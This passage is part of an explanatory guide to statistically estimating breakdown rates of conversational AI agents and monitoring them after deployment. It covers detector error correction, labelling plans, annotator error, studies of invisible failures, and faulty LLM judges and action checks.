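The estimated breakdown rate is 8.6%, little more than half the raw rate of 15%. The detector's recall is 600/855, or 70%, and its false positive rate is 900/9,145, or 10%. Putting these into the correction formula gives 8.6% again.

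Each result has to be scaled up to the full log before recall is calculated, because flagged turns are heavily overrepresented in the labelled sample. The detector flagged 80 of the 92 breakdowns in that sample, so calculating recall without scaling would give 87%.

With these numbers, the 95% interval for the breakdown rate is about ±1.7 percentage points. Labelling 600 turns chosen at random from the whole log would give ±2.2 points, and matching ±1.7 would take about 980 labels, so the detector saves more than a third of the labelling. Unflagged turns should get the larger share of the labels because there are so many of them in the log. Ameur and colleagues' rule for dividing labels efficiently would give them about two thirds, which is the share used in this example.

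The recall is much less certain than the breakdown rate because it depends on only 12 missed breakdowns. The true share of breakdowns among the unflagged turns could easily be between 1.7% and 5.2%, and that uncertainty alone puts the recall between about 58% and 80%. A developer who needs a more precise estimate has to label more unflagged turns.

These intervals assume that the labels are correct. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two annotators independently checked 80 test conversations. One found 15 defects and the other found nine. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. Several people should therefore label each turn without seeing the detector's output. With five annotators per turn, this plan would require 3,000 judgements in total.

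If a sample contains several turns from each conversation, the developer can calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole conversations, as for a detector's scores. If the error rates come from a separate labelled sample, the interval must also reflect the uncertainty in those rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, did this by randomly varying the judge's measured error rates in each of 10,000 draws before applying the correction.

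Ung and Sharma suggest starting smaller, with about 100 examples that people have marked pass or fail. They use roughly 20 as examples in the judge's prompt, 40 to improve the prompt and 40 for a final check. If half of the final 40 are failures, a measured recall of 80% is uncertain by about 18 points either way. An estimate this imprecise can reveal a very poor judge, but it can't be relied on to correct a breakdown rate.

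To compare two versions, the developer should repeat the labelling for each one, since the detector's error rates may have changed. If both have intervals of 1.7 points either way, the difference between them is uncertain by about 2.5 points. A fall from 8.6% to 7.5% would then be weak evidence of improvement, but a fall to 5% would be convincing. In Ung and Sharma's example, one evaluator scores 84% on 50 conversations and another scores 88%. If the two sets are separate, the four-point difference is uncertain by about 14 points. In simulated tests, the developer can test both versions with the same personas and tasks, and comparing the results task by task usually narrows the interval.

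### Monitoring a deployed agent

After release, most teams still rely on people to judge their agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 deployed or pilot systems and interviewed 20 teams. Of the deployed systems, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, with model judges as an additional check. Three quarters of the teams used no formal benchmark and depended on expert feedback or on testing versions against each other on live users.

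Waiting for users to complain would miss many problems. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found failures in 63%, and in 79% of the failed conversations the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Many users sent only one message and so had no opportunity to object, but users still gave no sign in 50% of the longer failed conversations. When models from early 2026 answered 2,000 of the single-message requests, failures were much rarer but still mostly invisible.

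These percentages are rough because Claude, rather than people, labeled the 100,000 conversations. Another model agreed with Claude on 94% of labels in a test, but both worked from the same conversation summaries, and they agreed less when they read the conversations themselves. Also, many invisible failures, such as a false answer that the user believes, are not breakdowns.

Some failures are visible only in the agent's actions. A bank's agent, for example, may hold a smooth conversation without verifying the caller's identity. *PRISM* (2026), a study of 35 business agents, identifies four causes of most faults that appeared after changes: the agent skips a required tool, breaks a rule, does steps in the wrong order or jumps ahead to the last step. Lyft therefore compares the agent's tool calls with the expected action, such as granting a refund the customer was due, and uses a language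 model only for judgements that need interpretation.

Automatic action checks don't capture everything users care about. In Zhou and colleagues' study, a program scored each conversation by whether the final database was correct. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and incomplete or unsuccessful in 33% of those that passed. Customers may not know that an order is wrong, and they may dislike a correct refusal, so their judgments measure something other than whether the database is correct.

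A company also has to act on what its monitoring finds. Zhang and colleagues, who work for the vendor of a food-ordering agent, examined the automatic check that decided whether test conversations passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, people found 23 defects, but the check passed all 100. In a later analysis of 220 conversations, the language model behind the scoring wrote notes about suspected faults in 125. The check failed a conversation only when the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule, so the notes had no effect.

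Many of the notes described serious problems with the customer's basket or with confirming the order. The scoring form offered only three categories, and 113 of 114 such notes ended up under "brand voice". The test conversations deliberately included many difficult situations, so live customers might encounter fewer of these faults. But when the observed failure rate is zero, the correction formula can't give a useful estimate, because it returns zero or a negative number however many failures people find.

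The judge may also be much worse than anyone suspects. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that a language model grading database queries at a telecoms company agreed with people hardly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.04. A replacement judge reached 0.72. Only a comparison with human labels from the same system could reveal the difference.

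Ung and Sharma recommend reviewing errors every week or two. If people label 20 flagged and 40 unflagged turns each week, they complete the 600-turn plan in ten weeks and may notice new kinds of failure along the way. When the agent or the detector changes, they must restart the count because the older labels describe a different system.

A team that checks the interval every week and stops as soon as the result looks good will often stop on a lucky week. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of results and checked the intervals after every result. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the streams. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, though they were wider. A team without such intervals can get much the same protection by setting its decision date in advance.
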